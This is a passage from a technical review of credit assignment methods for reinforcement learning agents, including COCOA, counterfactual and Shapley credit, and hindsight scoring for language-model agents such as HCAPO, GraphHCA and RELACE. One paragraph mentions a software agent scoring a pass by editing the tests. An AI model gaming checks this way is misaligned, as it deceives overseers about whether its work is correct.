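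As the distance between key and door increased from 20 to 100 steps, the other methods collected the treasure less and less often, while COCOA's results stayed fairly stable. The experiment was careful by the field's standards, with each method's settings tuned on 30 random seeds and then evaluated on 30 new ones. But the task suits COCOA very well, because the distracting rewards are unrelated to the key and their sources can be identified from their values.

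### Mixed-up tasks and rewards of equal value

A second test, task interleaving, mixed several small problems. In each of five contexts, the agent had to choose the better of two objects, one on its left and one on its right. The reward for a correct choice came later, sometimes after choices in other contexts, and up to three contexts could have rewards pending at once. In a comparison with five seeds, agents trained with either version of COCOA made more correct choices than those trained with the other methods. The coefficients of COCOA-reward were large only when a choice and a reward belonged to the same context, while the state-based coefficients mixed the contexts.

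COCOA-reward can distinguish rewards only by their size. To test this weakness, Meulemans and colleagues changed the key-to-door task so that the treasure was worth the same as one of the two kinds of apple. COCOA-reward performed noticeably worse after the change, while COCOA-feature still performed well.

For example, suppose the agent collects 50 apples on average, each giving the same reward as the treasure, and the key adds one treasure. If the agent picks up the key half the time, the expected number of these rewards is 51 with the key and 50.5 overall, so the key's coefficient is about +0.01. This is still correct, because multiplying it by the 50 or so rewards gives the right total. But the classifier now has to detect a 1% difference, whereas before it had to learn that the treasure never appears without the key.

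Learned features also helped when a reward changed. In a version with 40 steps and no door, the treasure became harmful after 60,000 episodes. COCOA-feature adapted almost at once because the key still led to the same object and only the sign of the reward had changed. COCOA-reward had to learn about a new reward value, and the methods based on value functions had to revise their estimates for every state that led to the treasure.

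For an agent that completes software tasks, the same reward may result from very different behavior. A score of 1 could mean that the tests passed because the code was correct or because the agent edited the tests. COCOA-reward would treat both as one outcome and credit actions that made either more likely. This credit is still correct for earning reward, but a more detailed description of the outcome would show which actions led to which kind of success.

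### Rare rewards, unusual rewards and large sets of actions

Meulemans and colleagues note that the classifier can learn only from recent episodes, because h depends on the current policy, and that COCOA-reward learns nothing useful from steps without a reward. If an agent succeeds in one episode out of 50, only that episode provides an example of success for estimating the coefficients. They suggest learning a model of the environment instead and computing the coefficients from simulated episodes. This model can use all past episodes, because the environment doesn't depend on the policy, but learning it is itself difficult.

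A second limitation arises when rewards take many values. If every state has its own reward, the reward identifies the state, and COCOA becomes as noisy as the state-based method. A small change to the credential example causes this. Suppose a success is worth 1 without the extra files and 0.999 with them, to account for storage. The exact reward now shows whether the agent copied the files, so copying gets +0.999 in one kind of success and −1 in the other. Copying lowers the reward for a success by only 0.001, which is tiny compared with this noise.

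Rounding the reward before using it as the description removes the noise. Both kinds of success then count as the same outcome, and copying has a coefficient of zero. Rounding introduces a small bias, because the agent no longer learns about the storage cost. Adding random noise to the reward has a similar effect. Meulemans and colleagues proposed both remedies in an appendix but did not test them.

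COCOA also adds up a term for every available action. This is easy with the two to six actions in the paper's experiments, but impossible when an action is a paragraph of text or a tool call with arbitrary arguments. The COCOA paper describes an alternative that samples a few actions from the policy, independently of the one the agent took. This keeps the estimate correct on average but makes it noisier.

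Finally, COCOA can assign credit only after the rewards arrive. Meulemans and colleagues derived a version that stops partway through an episode and uses an estimated value for the rest. Because that value depends on the state, this version needs state-based coefficients for that part, which bring back the spurious contributions.

### Noisy rewards that arrive at once

*Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Ramesh, He and colleagues, 2026) identifies another source of noise. COCOA applies its coefficients only to later rewards, so a reward that arrives in the same step as an action still reinforces that action directly, even if the reward was pure luck.

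This matters in the credential example if the reward arrives in the same step as the copying. In every success, COCOA would then credit +1 to whichever choice the agent made at step 2, as REINFORCE without a baseline does. The average gradient for copying would still be zero, but its standard deviation would again be 0.35. The R-HCA method applies the hindsight ratio to immediate rewards too, which brings the standard deviation back to zero.

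An independent test compared both methods on the umbrella problem, in which only the first of 50 actions matters. Every step before the last gave a random reward of −0.08 or +0.12, and the last gave +0.02 or −0.02 depending on the first action. COCOA learned much more slowly than R-HCA, even when both used the exact h. With a learned h, both beat actor-critic methods, which rely on a learned value function, but the state-based version did not. This supports the case against conditioning on states.

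Ramesh and colleagues prove that R-HCA's variance is never higher than COCOA's if the only reward comes at the end, as it usually does for language-model agents. In that case, the two methods differ only at the last step. With other reward patterns, COCOA can have lower variance. In a small counterexample they constructed, COCOA's variance was 36 and R-HCA's was 44.

Their other experiments show when this kind of credit assignment helps. In a game of catching falling fruit, the paddle could freeze long before the fruit landed, and every intermediate step gave a random reward. When the paddle froze after four steps and the random rewards were large, the actor-critic method failed almost completely and R-HCA did well. When the random rewards were small, the actor-critic method was usually the best of the three methods.

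In Lunar Lander, where useful feedback follows each action quickly, the actor-critic method learned faster and scored far higher than all the hindsight methods. Ramesh and colleagues suspect that the classifier could not identify which action was responsible for a reward that depends on speed, tilt and contact with the ground. The rewards in this task also vary continuously, a case Meulemans and colleagues had warned about.

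### The effect of an intervention

Meulemans and colleagues explain that the coefficients in counterfactual contribution analysis measure the effect of an intervention. If the agent were returned to the same state many times and forced to take action a, with everything afterwards left to chance, the outcome would occur with some frequency. The coefficient compares this frequency with the frequency under the normal policy. Despite its name, the method doesn't reconstruct what would have happened in a particular episode.

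COCOA can estimate this from ordinary episodes because the policy chooses its action from the state alone. Once the state is known, nothing else influences both the action and the outcome, so a difference in outcomes must come from the action. Pooling episodes from different policies can break this assumption, and then a policy's habitual actions can get credit even when they don't contribute to the reward, as happened with RUDDER's forecasts.

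A counterfactual in the stricter sense changes one action and keeps everything else the same, including the luck. Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020) use this definition in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Meulemans and colleagues leave this extension of COCOA to future work, and *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) criticizes COCOA for lacking it. In the credential example, COCOA gives the request a coefficient of +0.6 in every success, including any in which the agent would have succeeded by luck without the credential.

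## Counterfactuals for a single episode: separating skill from luck

COCOA gives a request for the credential the same credit whether the success was lucky or depended on the request. Counterfactual Credit Assignment (CCA) and Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment are designed to remove the effect of luck from the credit in each episode.

### Acting differently with the same luck

An intervention gives an average result, such as the agent succeeding 20% of the time without the credential. A counterfactual applies to one past episode, with the luck in that episode held fixed. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* contrasts the two as the questions "What would happen if" and "What would have happened if".

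To keep the luck the same, we need a model that represents it explicitly. A structural causal model does this by writing each result as a fixed function of its causes and a random input. In the credential example, let U be a random number between 0 and 1. The agent succeeds with the credential if U is at most 0.8, and without it if U is at most 0.2. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) gives a threshold model of this kind.

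Computing the counterfactual then takes three steps. We first infer the luck from what happened. If the agent requested the credential and succeeded, U was between 0 and 0.8. We then change the action so that the agent doesn't request the credential. Finally, we work out the new result with the inferred luck. Without the credential, the agent succeeds only if U is at most 0.2, which is a quarter of the inferred range, so 25% of these successes would have happened anyway. This is higher than the 20% success rate under the intervention because a success is evidence of good luck.

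Other models of luck fit the same data but lead to different answers. The luck with the credential could be independent of the luck without it, or the two could be opposed, so that the agent succeeds without the credential only when U is above 0.8. In all three models, the agent succeeds 80% of the time with a request and 20% without one.

| Model of luck | Chance of success without the request, after a request that succeeded | The same chance, after a request that failed |
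|---|---|---|
| Shared threshold | 25% | 0% |
| Independent | 20% | 20% |
| Opposed | 0% | 100% |

No number of episodes can show which row is right, because nobody ever sees the same episode played both ways. Oberst and Sontag describe an assumption called monotonicity that determines the answer when the result has only two possible values. It says that an action that raises the chance of success on average never turns a success into a failure. Only the first row satisfies this. The assumption is often plausible but can't be tested.

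For outcomes with more than two possible values, Oberst and Sontag propose the Gumbel-max causal model, which many later papers adopted. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) objects that this is one of many models that fit the data, so its counterfactuals may be wrong. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) instead calculates upper and lower bounds that hold for every model meeting certain conditions, including a form of monotonicity. Without such conditions, the bounds are often as wide as 0 to 1, as they are for the failed request in the table.

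This ambiguity matters more for explaining an episode than for learning. Each row of the table averages to 20% over successes and failures, so the average credit for a request is the same in all three models. The choice of model affects only how much the credit varies between episodes.

### A baseline that uses later events

Mesnard and colleagues illustrate CCA with Alice, who joins a football game with strangers. She plays badly, but her teammate Megan is excellent and scores the winning goal. REINFORCE would strengthen everything Alice did. An ordinary baseline doesn't help much, because before the game Alice could only guess that her team had an even chance of winning. After the game, she knows how good Megan is and can include that in the baseline, since her own actions didn't affect Megan's skill. The baseline then rises to nearly 1, so Alice's play gets almost no credit.

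In CCA, the credit for an action is

return − V(s, Φ)

where Φ is information from later in the episode and V(s, Φ) is the expected return given both the state and that information.

Φ must be independent of the action given the state. The action probabilities then don't depend on Φ, so the baseline cancels out of the average gradient, as an ordinary one does, and the gradient estimate is unbiased (Theorem 2 of the paper). The average squared credit is never larger than with the ordinary baseline V(s).

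Suppose we later learn from the log of a credential episode what kind of server the agent faced. On 20% of servers the task succeeds regardless, on 60% it succeeds only with the credential, and on 20% it always fails. At the start, the expected returns for these servers are 1, 0.5 and 0. A request therefore gets credit of 0, +0.5 or 0, which averages to its true advantage of +0.3. The average squared credit at step 1 falls from 0.25 to 0.15. At step 2, the server and the state determine the result, so copying the files gets zero credit in every episode.

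The baseline no longer works if Φ reveals the action. In the extreme case where Φ is the final result, the baseline always equals the return, and every action gets zero credit. Mesnard and colleagues call this a form of learned helplessness, because the agent attributes every outcome to chance. Their Theorem 1 corrects for this by multiplying the baseline by π/h, where h is the probability of the action given Φ. When Φ is the return, this gives the return form of hindsight credit assignment. Theorem 1 also states the condition on h that Harutyunyan and colleagues left out of their Proposition 1.

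In practice, one network reads the whole episode and produces Φ, and another predicts the return from Φ and the state. A classifier also predicts the action from Φ and the state, and training penalises Φ when the classifier's probabilities differ from the policy's. The method can only help if the episode contains evidence about the luck.

Mesnard and colleagues tested how much a leak matters on a one-step task with noisy rewards. Adding noise badly hurt an ordinary policy gradient method but hardly affected CCA. With very little noise, however, CCA did worse than the ordinary method because Φ was not perfectly independent of the action, so the agent attributed some of its own effect to chance. Weakening the penalty made this much worse.

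CCA also did well on a key-to-door task in which opening the door was worth only 1 and each of ten apples was worth 1 or 10, with the value chosen at random once per episode. An ordinary actor-critic method needed about three billion steps to open the door 80% of the time, while CCA solved the task quickly and consistently. When every apple was worth 1, both methods solved the task perfectly. Both forms of hindsight credit assignment struggled even on this easier version.

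### Sharing credit among several actions

Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment (Li et al., 2026) replays the episode in a simulator with some of the actions replaced. It builds on *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions* (Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim, 2025), which explains why replacing one action at a time is not enough. If rain and a sprinkler both wet the grass, removing either one alone leaves the grass wet, so each would seem to have had no effect.

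The Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players, deals with this by considering every subset. Here the actions are the players. For a subset Z of the actions, let

f(Z) = Y − Y^Z

where Y is the actual return and Y^Z is the return when the baseline policy chooses the actions in Z instead. The credit for the action at step t, in an episode of T steps, is

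φₜ = Σ_Z [ |Z|! (T − |Z| − 1)! / T! ] × [ f(Z with t added) − f(Z) ]

The sum covers every subset Z that leaves out step t, and |Z| is the number of actions in it. The weights are the same as those from replacing all the actions one by one in a random order and recording how much the return changes at step t. In the two-step episode, the credit for copying is

½ f(copying) + ½ [ f(both) − f(request) ]

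The credits in an episode add up to its return minus the return in a simulation where the baseline policy chooses every action. During training, Li and colleagues use the agent's current policy as the baseline policy, so the replacement action may be the same as the original.

They set four criteria for causal credit:

- Admissibility: an action that does not cause the outcome gets zero credit.
- Power: an action that causes the outcome gets non-zero credit.
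- Normality: for the same effect, an action gets more credit if the baseline policy was more likely to do something else that would have changed the outcome.
- Effect scaling: with the same baseline policy, an action with a larger effect gets more credit.

Theorem 3.2 of the paper states that Shapley credit meets all four.

### Does copying the files get zero credit?

The answer depends on how the simulator treats luck. In the algorithm that Li and colleagues describe, the simulated episode starts from the original first state. The baseline policy chooses the actions in Z. The other actions stay the same if the simulated state matches the one in the original episode, and otherwise the current policy chooses new ones. The simulator reuses the original reward and next state only if both the state and the action match the original episode, and otherwise it draws new ones.

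This rule depends on Assumption 3.3, which says that luck is independent across state-action pairs. Li and colleagues point out that this doesn't restrict the environment, because every Markov decision process has a causal model that satisfies the assumption. But it does restrict the causal model to the kind in the second row of the earlier table, where the luck after one action gives no information about the luck after another.

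Suppose the agent requested the credential and copied the files, and the simulator replaces only the copying. Half the time the replacement is the same action and nothing changes. The other half, the simulator draws a new reward, which averages 0.8. The actual reward minus the simulated reward therefore averages ½(1 − 0.8) = +0.1 in a success and ½(0 − 0.8) = −0.4 in a failure. Neither difference is zero, but they average to zero across episodes because successes are four times as common as failures.

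The full Shapley formula gives these credits, averaged over all possible simulations. "Shared luck" means the threshold model, in which U stays the same.

| Episode | Step 1, redrawn or shared luck | Step 2, redrawn luck | Step 2, shared luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests, succeeds | +0.375 | +0.075 | 0 |
| Requests, fails | 0 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Does not request, succeeds | 0 | +0.3 | 0 |
| Does not request, fails | −0.375 | −0.075 | 0 |

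The credits for step 2 are the same whether or not the agent copies the files. Copying gets exactly zero credit in every episode with shared luck, but only on average with redrawn luck, where the standard deviation is 0.15. That is still much less than the 0.5 under uniform credit.

Theorem 3.2 doesn't rule this out. In a model with independent luck, copying counts as a cause because changing it means a new random draw, which can change the result. The theorem's guarantee is therefore weaker than it seems, since an action that doesn't affect the chance of reward can still get credit in an individual episode.

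The paper is inconsistent on this point. In one of its examples, a single-step task, the return is 100 times a fair coin toss, plus 1 if the agent picks the better action. Li and colleagues state that the action's effect is 1 with zero variance. That is true only if the actual and counterfactual episodes use the same coin toss, but their algorithm would toss the coin again.

The table also contains an exception to the power criterion. A request followed by a failure gets zero credit with redrawn luck, even though requests affect the outcome, because the two halves of the formula, −0.05 and +0.05, cancel. The proof in the 2026 paper does not account for such cancellations. In 2025, Lee and colleagues claimed only a weaker version, which allows for rare exceptions.

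### What happens to the average gradient

Lemma 3.5 of the Shapley paper states that giving each action its own Shapley credit produces the same average policy gradient as REINFORCE. This holds in the credential example because a request averages +0.3 and copying averages 0.

However, the proof that the average gradient is correct covers only the case where every action gets the episode's total credit, which is uniform credit again, and not the case where each action gets only its own share. Li and colleagues add up all the credits in the episode, which gives the actual return minus the return of a fully simulated episode. The simulated return does not depend on the actual actions, so it works as a baseline and cancels out of the average gradient.

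Suppose an agent finds a username at step 1 with probability ½ and a password at step 2 with probability ½, and gets a reward of 1 only if it finds both. Once it has the username, finding the password has a true advantage of +0.5 but a Shapley credit of +0.375, and failing to find it has a true advantage of −0.5 but a Shapley credit of −0.375. The Shapley credits are smaller in magnitude because some simulations also replace step 1, and when the agent doesn't find the username in those simulations, the password makes no difference. Step 1 receives the difference in credit.

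With the current policy as the baseline policy, an action's average credit is its advantage multiplied by the chance that the simulation is still in the original state when the action is taken. This credit always has the right sign, so the agent can still learn, but later actions may get too little of it. In a 100-step episode with two equally likely choices per step and a state that records every choice, the last action's average credit would be about 2% of its advantage.

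Li and colleagues also conclude, in Theorem 3.7, that maximising the total Shapley credit leads to the same best policy as maximising the return. This is true if the baseline policy stays fixed. If the baseline is always the current policy, the expected total is zero for every policy, so we cannot use the total to find the best policy.

### Estimating the credit from a few simulations

Computing exact Shapley values requires evaluating every subset of the actions, and a 100-step episode has about 10³⁰ of them. Li and colleagues therefore sample M subsets, favoring very small and very large ones, and run one simulation for each. Each simulation contributes to the credit of every action, positively for the actions it replaced and negatively for those it kept, with weights that make the estimate correct on average. For an episode of T steps, the agent takes (1 + M)T steps in total, including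 the original episode.

With few simulations, the estimates are very noisy. In the credential example, a single simulation gives each action a credit of −1.5, 0 or +1.5. With redrawn luck, the credit for copying then has a standard deviation of 0.83, which is worse than uniform credit. Three simulations per episode bring it just below 0.5. Even with shared luck, the standard deviation from a single simulation is 0.67, because copying's credit is zero only when the contributions from different subsets cancel out.

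The learning algorithm, φ-PPO, uses these estimates as rewards for PPO. Li and colleagues also add a replay buffer that favours episodes containing actions with large positive or negative credits.

### SkillLuck: a hundred steps with one or two that matter

In the SkillLuck task, the first of 100 actions chooses between two branches. On the skill branch, the last action determines whether the reward is 1 or 0. On the luck branch, a coin toss at step 2 determines it. The actions in between have no effect. The best policy chooses the skill branch and then the right last action, and it earns about twice as much reward as the luck branch.

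Li and colleagues ran each method with 50 random seeds and a limit of 3,000 episodes. φ-PPO used one simulation per episode. A run counted as successful if, for 200 episodes in a row, the probability of the best action stayed above 90% at every decision that mattered. Without added noise, several rival methods matched or beat φ-PPO. Li and colleagues attribute this to the error from using only one simulation.

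They then added random noise with a standard deviation of 3 to every reward. Over 100 steps, the total noise has a standard deviation of about 30, while the best policy gains only about 0.5 over the luck branch. φ-PPO now did better than all the other methods, and REINFORCE and PPO both failed. φ-PPO needed at most a quarter as many episodes, which more than made up for taking twice as many steps in each.

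Li and colleagues explain that the noise cancels because the real and simulated episodes share it. Under the algorithm as written, replacing a useless action in the middle redraws the noise for only one step, so the rest still cancels, but switching branches changes every later state and so redraws all the later noise. The result would be easier to explain if the simulator reused the same random numbers throughout, as in the coin example.

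The same question applies to Fork, a simpler task in the appendix. Only the first of 100 actions matters, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10 at every step. φ-PPO succeeded in all 1,000 runs, compared with about 58% for REINFORCE and 5% for PPO. The REINFORCE figure is close to the 50% that random drift would give.

### Combinatorial Lock: every step matters

In the Combinatorial Lock, the agent must choose the correct action at every step to earn a reward of 1 at the end. At any point it can take a shortcut that ends the episode with a reward of less than 0.5. There are no useless actions, so the task tests only whether a method can pass credit back from a distant reward.

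Li and colleagues used locks of 5 to 25 steps, 20 seeds and 16 simulations per episode. They started every method with one successful episode, because an agent choosing at random would complete a 25-step lock about once in 34 million attempts. All the rival methods had failed by 15 steps. Only φ-PPO with the replay buffer kept working beyond 10 steps, although it too got worse on the longest locks. Replacing actions at random almost always breaks a long correct sequence, so most simulations give no useful information.

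Both parts of the method were necessary, since φ-PPO failed without the special replay buffer and PPO failed even with it. With 16 simulations, each episode took 17 times as many steps, and although φ-PPO needed fewer episodes than the competing methods, it did not need fewer steps in total.

Li and colleagues compared the methods by total steps, but only φ-PPO could restart the simulator partway through an episode. They did not compare it with a simpler method that uses restarts to estimate the value of each state directly. All the training tasks had few enough states to list in a table, and they left tests on Atari games and simulated robots for future work. φ-PPO needs an environment that can return to an earlier state, which is often impossible once an agent has sent an email or changed a live database.

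### DoorKey: credit depends on the baseline policy

In the last example, Li and colleagues calculated credit for a single 13-step solution to DoorKey, a small grid world in which the agent picks up a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal. They used 4,096 simulations and two baseline policies, and did not train an agent.

When the baseline policy chose actions at random, all 13 steps got similar credit, because a random replacement at almost any point ruins the solution. The credit fell somewhat after the door, where a random agent is more likely to reach the goal by chance. The second baseline policy followed the shortest path to the goal, ignoring walls. It already made the right moves beyond the door, so those steps got almost no credit. The credit went equally to picking up the key, opening the door and the moves in the first room that this policy would not have made.

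With both baseline policies, picking up the key earned no immediate reward but got about as much credit as opening the door five steps later. The method can therefore give credit for acquiring a useful object, but the amount depends on the baseline policy used for comparison.

The same is true of the credential. Requesting it has an average credit of +0.6 compared with a baseline policy that never requests it, +0.3 compared with one that requests it half the time, and zero compared with one that always does. If the current policy is the baseline, the credit shrinks as the agent learns. An agent that requests the credential 99% of the time gets an average credit of only +0.006 for doing so, although the request still raises its chance of success from 20% to 80%.

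## Hindsight scoring for language-model agents

In an Atari game, a classifier for h has at most 18 actions to choose from, but a language-model agent acts by writing a sentence or a tool call. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ different strings of ten tokens. The agent rarely writes the same sentence twice in the same situation, so one cannot count how often that sentence appears in successful episodes.

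*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* introduced HCAPO (hindsight credit assignment policy optimisation) in March 2026. The method gives the agent's own language model the outcome of the episode and measures how plausible each action is under the model, given that outcome.

### From a successful ending to a score for each action

After an episode, HCAPO adds the final state to the prompt for each step. The model then computes the probability of the tokens that the agent wrote at that step, without generating any new text. For an action of n tokens, the score is

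score = exp[ (1/(τn)) Σⱼ log π(yⱼ | earlier tokens, state, final state) ]

With τ = 1, this is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so a long action does not score lower just for being long.

HCAPO divides each score by the mean score of the episode's actions and limits the result to between 0.8 and 1.2. For example, scores of 0.95, 0.60 and 0.85 have a mean of 0.80, so their ratios are about 1.19, 0.75 and 1.06, and the limit raises the 0.75 to 0.8. HCAPO sets τ to 5 in training, which moves all scores closer to 1. The ratios for the same three actions would then be about 1.04, 0.95 and 1.02.

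HCAPO multiplies the ratio by the episode's return, discounted by a factor of 0.95 for each remaining step. It then subtracts the mean of these values across the group of episodes for the same task and divides by their standard deviation. A "do-no-harm" mask sets any negative result in a successful episode to zero. HCAPO adds the masked values to GRPO's uniform credit.

In a failed episode the return is 0, so every step has a value of 0 whatever its hindsight score. The scores therefore distinguish between actions only in successful episodes. If an agent requests the credential and then fails the task, HCAPO assigns the request as much blame as every other action in the episode.

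### Why a strong habit scores well

The true hindsight ratio is h divided by π. HCAPO treats this ratio as intractable because there are so many possible actions. But a language model can easily compute the probability of text it has already written, and the policy update needs that probability anyway.

They replace π with the episode's mean score and justify this by the law of total probability, under which π is the average of h over all possible outcomes. But that average is over outcomes for one action in one state, while the episode's mean score is over different actions in different states, all with the same outcome, so there is no reason for the two to be equal.

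Suppose the agent in the credential example still requests the credential half the time but now copies the files 99% of the time. Even if the prompted model gave the exact hindsight probabilities, HCAPO would rank the two actions in the wrong order (here with τ = 1):

| Action, in a success | π | h | True ratio, h/π | HCAPO's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests the credential | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.6 | 0.89 |
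| Copies the files | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 | 1.11 |

The copying gets more credit because it is easy to predict. If a habit with a score of 0.99 were added to the episode with scores of 0.95, 0.60 and 0.85, it would also get the highest ratio, about 1.17. The firmer the habit, the more credit HCAPO gives it. If the agent had done each action half the time, the ratios would have been 1.23 for the request and 0.77 for the copying, which is the right order. HCAPO's shortcut therefore works best when all the actions were about equally predictable beforehand.

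Using the final state also brings back the spurious contributions that COCOA was designed to avoid, since the last screen may list the copied files. That screen may also show no trace of an early acquisition. HCAPO had a similar problem in household tasks, where the model easily recognised cleaning an object as useful but sometimes gave lower scores to the steps that made it possible, such as walking to a place or opening a container.

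Their optional remedy is to average each step's value with the next step's. This moves credit back by only one step, so it would do little to credit the agent's request for a credential it used twenty steps later.

### HCAPO's results

The main tests used two simulated environments. In ALFWorld, the agent reads descriptions of a house and carries out chores such as cooling a potato and putting it on a table, with a limit of 50 steps. In WebShop, it has up to 15 steps to find and buy a product that matches a written request. With Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, the average success rates over three seeds were:

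| Benchmark | GRPO | GiGPO | HCAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 77.6% | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| WebShop | 66.1% | 72.8% | 73.8% |

HCAPO's gains over GRPO are large, but its lead over GiGPO, which compares actions taken from the same state, is smaller than the variation between seeds. Averaging adjacent steps raised HCAPO's ALFWorld result to 96.9%, but made almost no difference with the 1.5-billion-parameter model (87.0% against 87.2%).

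The HCAPO paper takes its GRPO and GiGPO figures from the GiGPO paper instead of rerunning those methods. Two later papers report about 75% for GRPO on WebShop with the same model, which is higher than HCAPO's result. HCAPO's gain on ALFWorld is more robust, since those papers report 73.4% and 83.3% for GRPO there.

The only ablation varied the weight on the hindsight term. With the smaller model, ALFWorld success rose from 72.8% at a weight of 0 to 79.7%, 84.4% and 87.0% at weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 1. But the weight scales the hindsight ratio and the discounting together, and raising it also makes the updates larger. The ablation did not include a version with every ratio set to 1, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from hindsight.

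### Do redundant actions disappear?

Training with HCAPO reportedly reduced the share of redundant actions in WebShop, defined as those with a hindsight score of 0.9 or lower at τ = 1. This is weak evidence because the scores come from the method being evaluated. Training also tends to make a model assign higher probability to its usual actions, which would raise their scores even if the agent wasted just as many steps.

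Episode length is more independent evidence, since it is measured without the scores. GRPO's episodes averaged about 7.8 steps and HCAPO's about 5.8. A purchase can easily take six steps: searching, opening a product, choosing a fit, a colour and a size, and paying. HCAPO's agents therefore seem to have had few steps left to cut.

The reason the episodes became shorter is less clear. The developers write that HCAPO penalises redundant steps, but the mask prevents the hindsight term from being negative in a success. If half the episodes in a group succeed, then ignoring discounting, GRPO gives every action in a success +1 and the hindsight term adds between about +0.6 and +1.4. Even the lowest-scoring action therefore gets about +1.6, compared with +2.4 for the highest. If every episode succeeds, GRPO gives no credit, and low-scoring actions get zero because the mask prevents negative credit.

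HCAPO can still make a redundant action less likely by reinforcing the alternatives more strongly, because the action probabilities in each state must add up to 1. Failed episodes also lower the probability of any redundant actions they contain.

Discounting is another likely cause. At a given step number, an episode that succeeds two steps sooner has values about 11% higher, which is more than the difference between the highest and lowest ratios in the three-action example with τ = 5. GRPO, the only baseline in the length comparison, does not discount. More frequent success could also shorten the average episode if failures often run to the step limit, but replacing 15-step failures with six-step successes in the extra 7.7% of episodes would save only about 0.7 of a step.

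### GraphHCA: a ratio from pooled episodes

GraphHCA, which Zhu and colleagues published in September 2026, estimates the hindsight ratio without asking a language model to judge the actions. For a success, this ratio is the chance of success after the action divided by the chance before it. In a deterministic environment, action a always leads from s to the same next state, s′. If the chance of success depends only on the current state, the chance after the action is simply the chance of success from s′. Writing Φ(s) for the chance of success from s, the ratio becomes

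h(a | s, success) / π(a | s) = Φ(s′) / Φ(s)

GraphHCA uses the logarithm of this ratio, log Φ(s′) − log Φ(s), as its credit, while RUDDER's optimal redistribution uses the difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Return decomposition and hindsight credit assignment therefore both depend on Φ(s) and Φ(s′) when there is a single success-or-failure reward and no randomness in the environment.

To estimate Φ, GraphHCA pools eight episodes of the same task and merges identical states, which turns the episodes into a graph. It sets Φ to 1 at a successful end and 0 at a failed one. Everywhere else, it repeatedly applies

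Φ(s) = 0.95 × average of Φ(s′) over the recorded transitions from s

until the values stop changing. Because of the factor 0.95, the values always settle, even if the graph contains loops. Failed episodes help too, because a failed episode may share states with successful ones, and its early steps can then earn positive credit.

GraphHCA raises any Φ below 0.01 to 0.01 before taking logarithms. It then standardises the credits of all transitions that leave the same state and adds the result to GRPO's credit. States that appear only once get no step-level credit.

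This fixes HCAPO's normalisation because both parts of the ratio now refer to the same decision. With exact values and no discounting, GraphHCA gives the true ratios for requesting and not requesting the credential. If the agent always copies the files in some state and copying always leads to the same next state, there is no variation to standardise, so copying gets zero credit.

### Where the graph can mislead

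The graph must not merge states that differ in important ways. If the state at step 2 did not show whether the agent held the credential, requesting it and not requesting it would lead to the same node, and GraphHCA would give both choices the same credit.

Standardising also removes the size of an effect. Suppose four of the eight episodes copy the files and four do not, the two choices lead to separate states, and every episode has a 50% chance of success whichever choice it makes. The two groups will have different numbers of successes 73% of the time. GraphHCA then gives one choice +1 and the other −1, just as it would if the choice had decided the outcome. These errors cancel over many groups, but the step-level credit for this kind of habit is about as noisy as GRPO's.

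Credit works differently for a useless action that leaves the state unchanged. Suppose the agent looks around half the time, which returns it to the same state, and finishes the task the other half. Without discounting, Φ is 1 and neither action gets any credit. With discounting, Φ is about 0.90, so looking around gets 0 and finishing gets +0.10. Standardising turns these into −1 and +1. The penalty for looking around therefore comes entirely from the discount. Discouraging the wasted step may be desirable, but the step did not reduce the agent's chance of success.

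Finally, random tool replies bring luck into the credit, as they do for forecasts taken only before and after a whole turn.

### GraphHCA's tests and ablations

Zhu and colleagues trained each model for 150 steps with three seeds. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, GraphHCA succeeded in 95.7% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 71.1% for GRPO and 91.0% for GraphGPO, which scores each transition by the shortest path to success in a similar graph. On WebShop, GraphHCA and GraphGPO both reached 81.3%. With the 7-billion-parameter model, GraphHCA reached 96.9% on ALFWorld and 82.4% on WebShop, though its WebShop result was only 0.4 points above those of GraphGPO and GiGPO. A vision-language model trained with GraphHCA solved 84.0% of levels in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle it played from images, compared with 81.6% for GraphGPO and 71.1% for GRPO.

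The most informative ablation replaced the average over next states with the maximum, which ranks actions by the shortest successful path. With the smaller model, ALFWorld success fell from 95.7% to 90.1%, close to GraphGPO's result. This suggests that how often success follows an action is useful information that the best observed path leaves out.

Step-level credit alone achieved 92.5% success, so it accounts for most of the improvement over GRPO. Success fell to 93.3% with a discount factor of 0.75 and to 90.7% with 0.55, but there was no run without discounting. Changing the floor from 0.01 to 0.0001 or 0.000001 gave 94.1% and 94.9%, respectively. The graph calculations took about 0.14 seconds per training step, less than 0.1% of the total time. HCAPO's extra pass through the language model took 8.3% of its training time.

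GraphHCA depends on the agent revisiting the same states. ALFWorld, WebShop and Sokoban have recognisable rooms, pages and boards, so episodes often share states. An agent that writes a large program may never reach exactly the same state twice, and GraphHCA would then reduce to GRPO.

### RELACE: scoring each action with and without the outcome

In *RELACE*, Chakrabarti and Indurthi (October 2026) noted that HCAPO's theory requires the ratio of an action's hindsight probability to its original probability, but its estimator never computes the original probability. RELACE scores each action twice, first under the original prompt and then under one that contains the episode's final observation, and divides the second score by the first. An action that scores 0.99 under both prompts therefore gets a ratio of 1.

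RELACE then divides these ratios by their mean over the episode and clips the results to between 0.8 and 1.2. In the example with the strong copying habit, exact probabilities would give ratios of 1.6 for the request and 1 for the copying. Dividing by their mean of 1.3 and clipping changes these to 1.2 and 0.8, so RELACE restores the correct order.

The method multiplies these weights by the discounted return, averages the products over adjacent steps, and compares the results among actions taken from matching states. Two states match if their text is at least 95% similar. As in HCAPO, the method masks out negative step-level credit in successful episodes and adds the rest to GRPO's credit.

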